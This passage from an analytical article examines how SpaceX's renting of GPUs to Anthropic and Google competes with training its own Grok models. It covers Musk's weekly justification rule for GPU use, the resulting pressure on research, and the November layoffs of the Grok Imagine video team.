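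Training also looks much more expensive once the lost rent is included. The V9-sized model in the earlier example needed 100,000 GPUs for 52 days. SpaceX could have rented those GPUs out for about $660 million at Anthropic's original price, or $1.4 billion at Google's. To keep Musk's promise of a new model trained from scratch every month, SpaceX would therefore have had to give up a large part of its rental income or buy many more chips.

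### What the measure does to research

Musk made some engineers explain in the group chat every week why they needed their GPUs. He had good reason to ask, given xAI's low utilisation in the spring and the reports of pointless reruns. An engineer who has to explain the purpose of a job can't satisfy Musk just by keeping the machines busy. Managers can also weigh a project against the GPUs' rental price. Without that comparison, every team is likely to think its own work is worth the chips.

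Research often earns nothing for a long time. Suppose a researcher wants 2,000 GPUs for a week to test a new way of choosing training data. At Anthropic's original price, the lost rent would be about $1.8 million. Even a failed test would be useful, because it would help the company avoid the same mistake in a full training run. But the researcher would have to report the $1.8 million that week, and might be unable to show the benefit for months. An engineer who could be fired for waste will be tempted to propose only tests that are likely to work.

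The effect on revenue per chip is also easier to measure for work on the data centre than for work on the model. SpaceX can quickly calculate the gain when an engineer repairs a network and 1,000 idle GPUs start earning rent, but it is hard to tell which customers stay because a researcher improved Grok's judgement in long programming tasks. The measure therefore favours the work that people from Starlink and Starship do well over research, where xAI had lost most of its experts.

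### SpaceX cuts Grok Imagine

Within a week in November, SpaceX laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine. That was most of the team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*, which cites people familiar with the situation. Internetua, a Ukrainian news site that summarised the New York Times story, reports that SpaceX had also stopped developing its AI companions.

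The cuts fit Musk's measure. Making a video takes far more computing than writing a short answer, and people who make clips for fun usually pay less than companies that use AI to write software. The chips that Imagine used could earn money from Anthropic instead. It isn't certain that this was the reason, because Imagine also had strong competitors and Musk had cut parts of the same team earlier in the year.

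Musk had reportedly paused Macrohard in March, so of the four areas he had set up in February, only the chatbot and coding remained largely intact. That may have helped Grok, because xAI had earlier spread its researchers over too many products. It was also a sign that the extra engineers from SpaceX hadn't given Musk enough capacity to compete in everything he had planned.

SpaceX apparently made the layoffs because it didn't expect the video team to earn enough from the chips the team needed. The layoffs don't mean that rocket engineers took these people's jobs, since specialists in video models and engineers who design cooling systems do quite different work, and SpaceX had the money to keep both.

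### Did the rent pay for Grok or replace it?

From the start, SpaceX had presented renting out computing power as compatible with developing its own AI. In a prospectus passage quoted in Willison (2026), the company told investors that it could use its computing power for products such as Grok 5 and also rent some of it to others. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 at the time, and Anthropic's first contract covered chips at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

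On this account, the rent pays for more attempts at a better Grok. At the full rates, the two contracts would bring in nearly three-quarters as much each quarter as the AI division invested in the third quarter, before electricity, staff and other running costs. Starlink could not have paid that much. A company that earns money from its spare chips can also wait longer for a model to succeed than one that has to borrow for every new cluster, as xAI did before the merger.

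Colossus 1 is the best example in favour of this view. The Next Web reported in June that SpaceX had struggled to connect it to its other sites for training. Grok therefore lost less from Anthropic's use of it than one would expect from the number of chips. If SpaceX rented out only chips that were too old, too slow or too far away to train Grok well, Grok would lose almost nothing.

But the enlarged contract makes that harder to believe. Anthropic's monthly payment at full capacity is two and a half times what it first agreed to pay, so it presumably pays for many chips beyond the ones SpaceX couldn't use. Google probably rents modern chips too, judging by the price. Musk's warnings about waste would make little sense if his engineers had plenty of good GPUs to spare. By November the two uses were competing for at least some of the chips.

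SpaceX had also warned in its prospectus that renting to competitors could complicate its operations, according to 凤凰网. When several groups share a site, someone has to decide whose machines get repaired first and who waits when power is short. An outside customer can invoke a contract and leave if the service is poor, but Grok's researchers can't. Unless SpaceX reserves enough machines for the researchers, they may have to schedule training around the customers' needs.

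SpaceX could use the new buildings planned in Arizona and Texas for later versions of Grok, or rent them to whoever pays most. Musk's measure favors renting as long as Claude and Google's models earn more per GPU than Grok does. He could still choose Grok, since he controls the company and has often spent money on projects that took years to pay off.

Musk didn't name the engineers he praised in June, so they are difficult to trace. Some may be among the 300 who later joined, while others may have returned to Starlink or Starship when their job was finished. Those who stayed to work on the data centres had come to help Grok catch up with Claude, but a more reliable network or a quicker repair at Colossus now also helped Anthropic run Claude.
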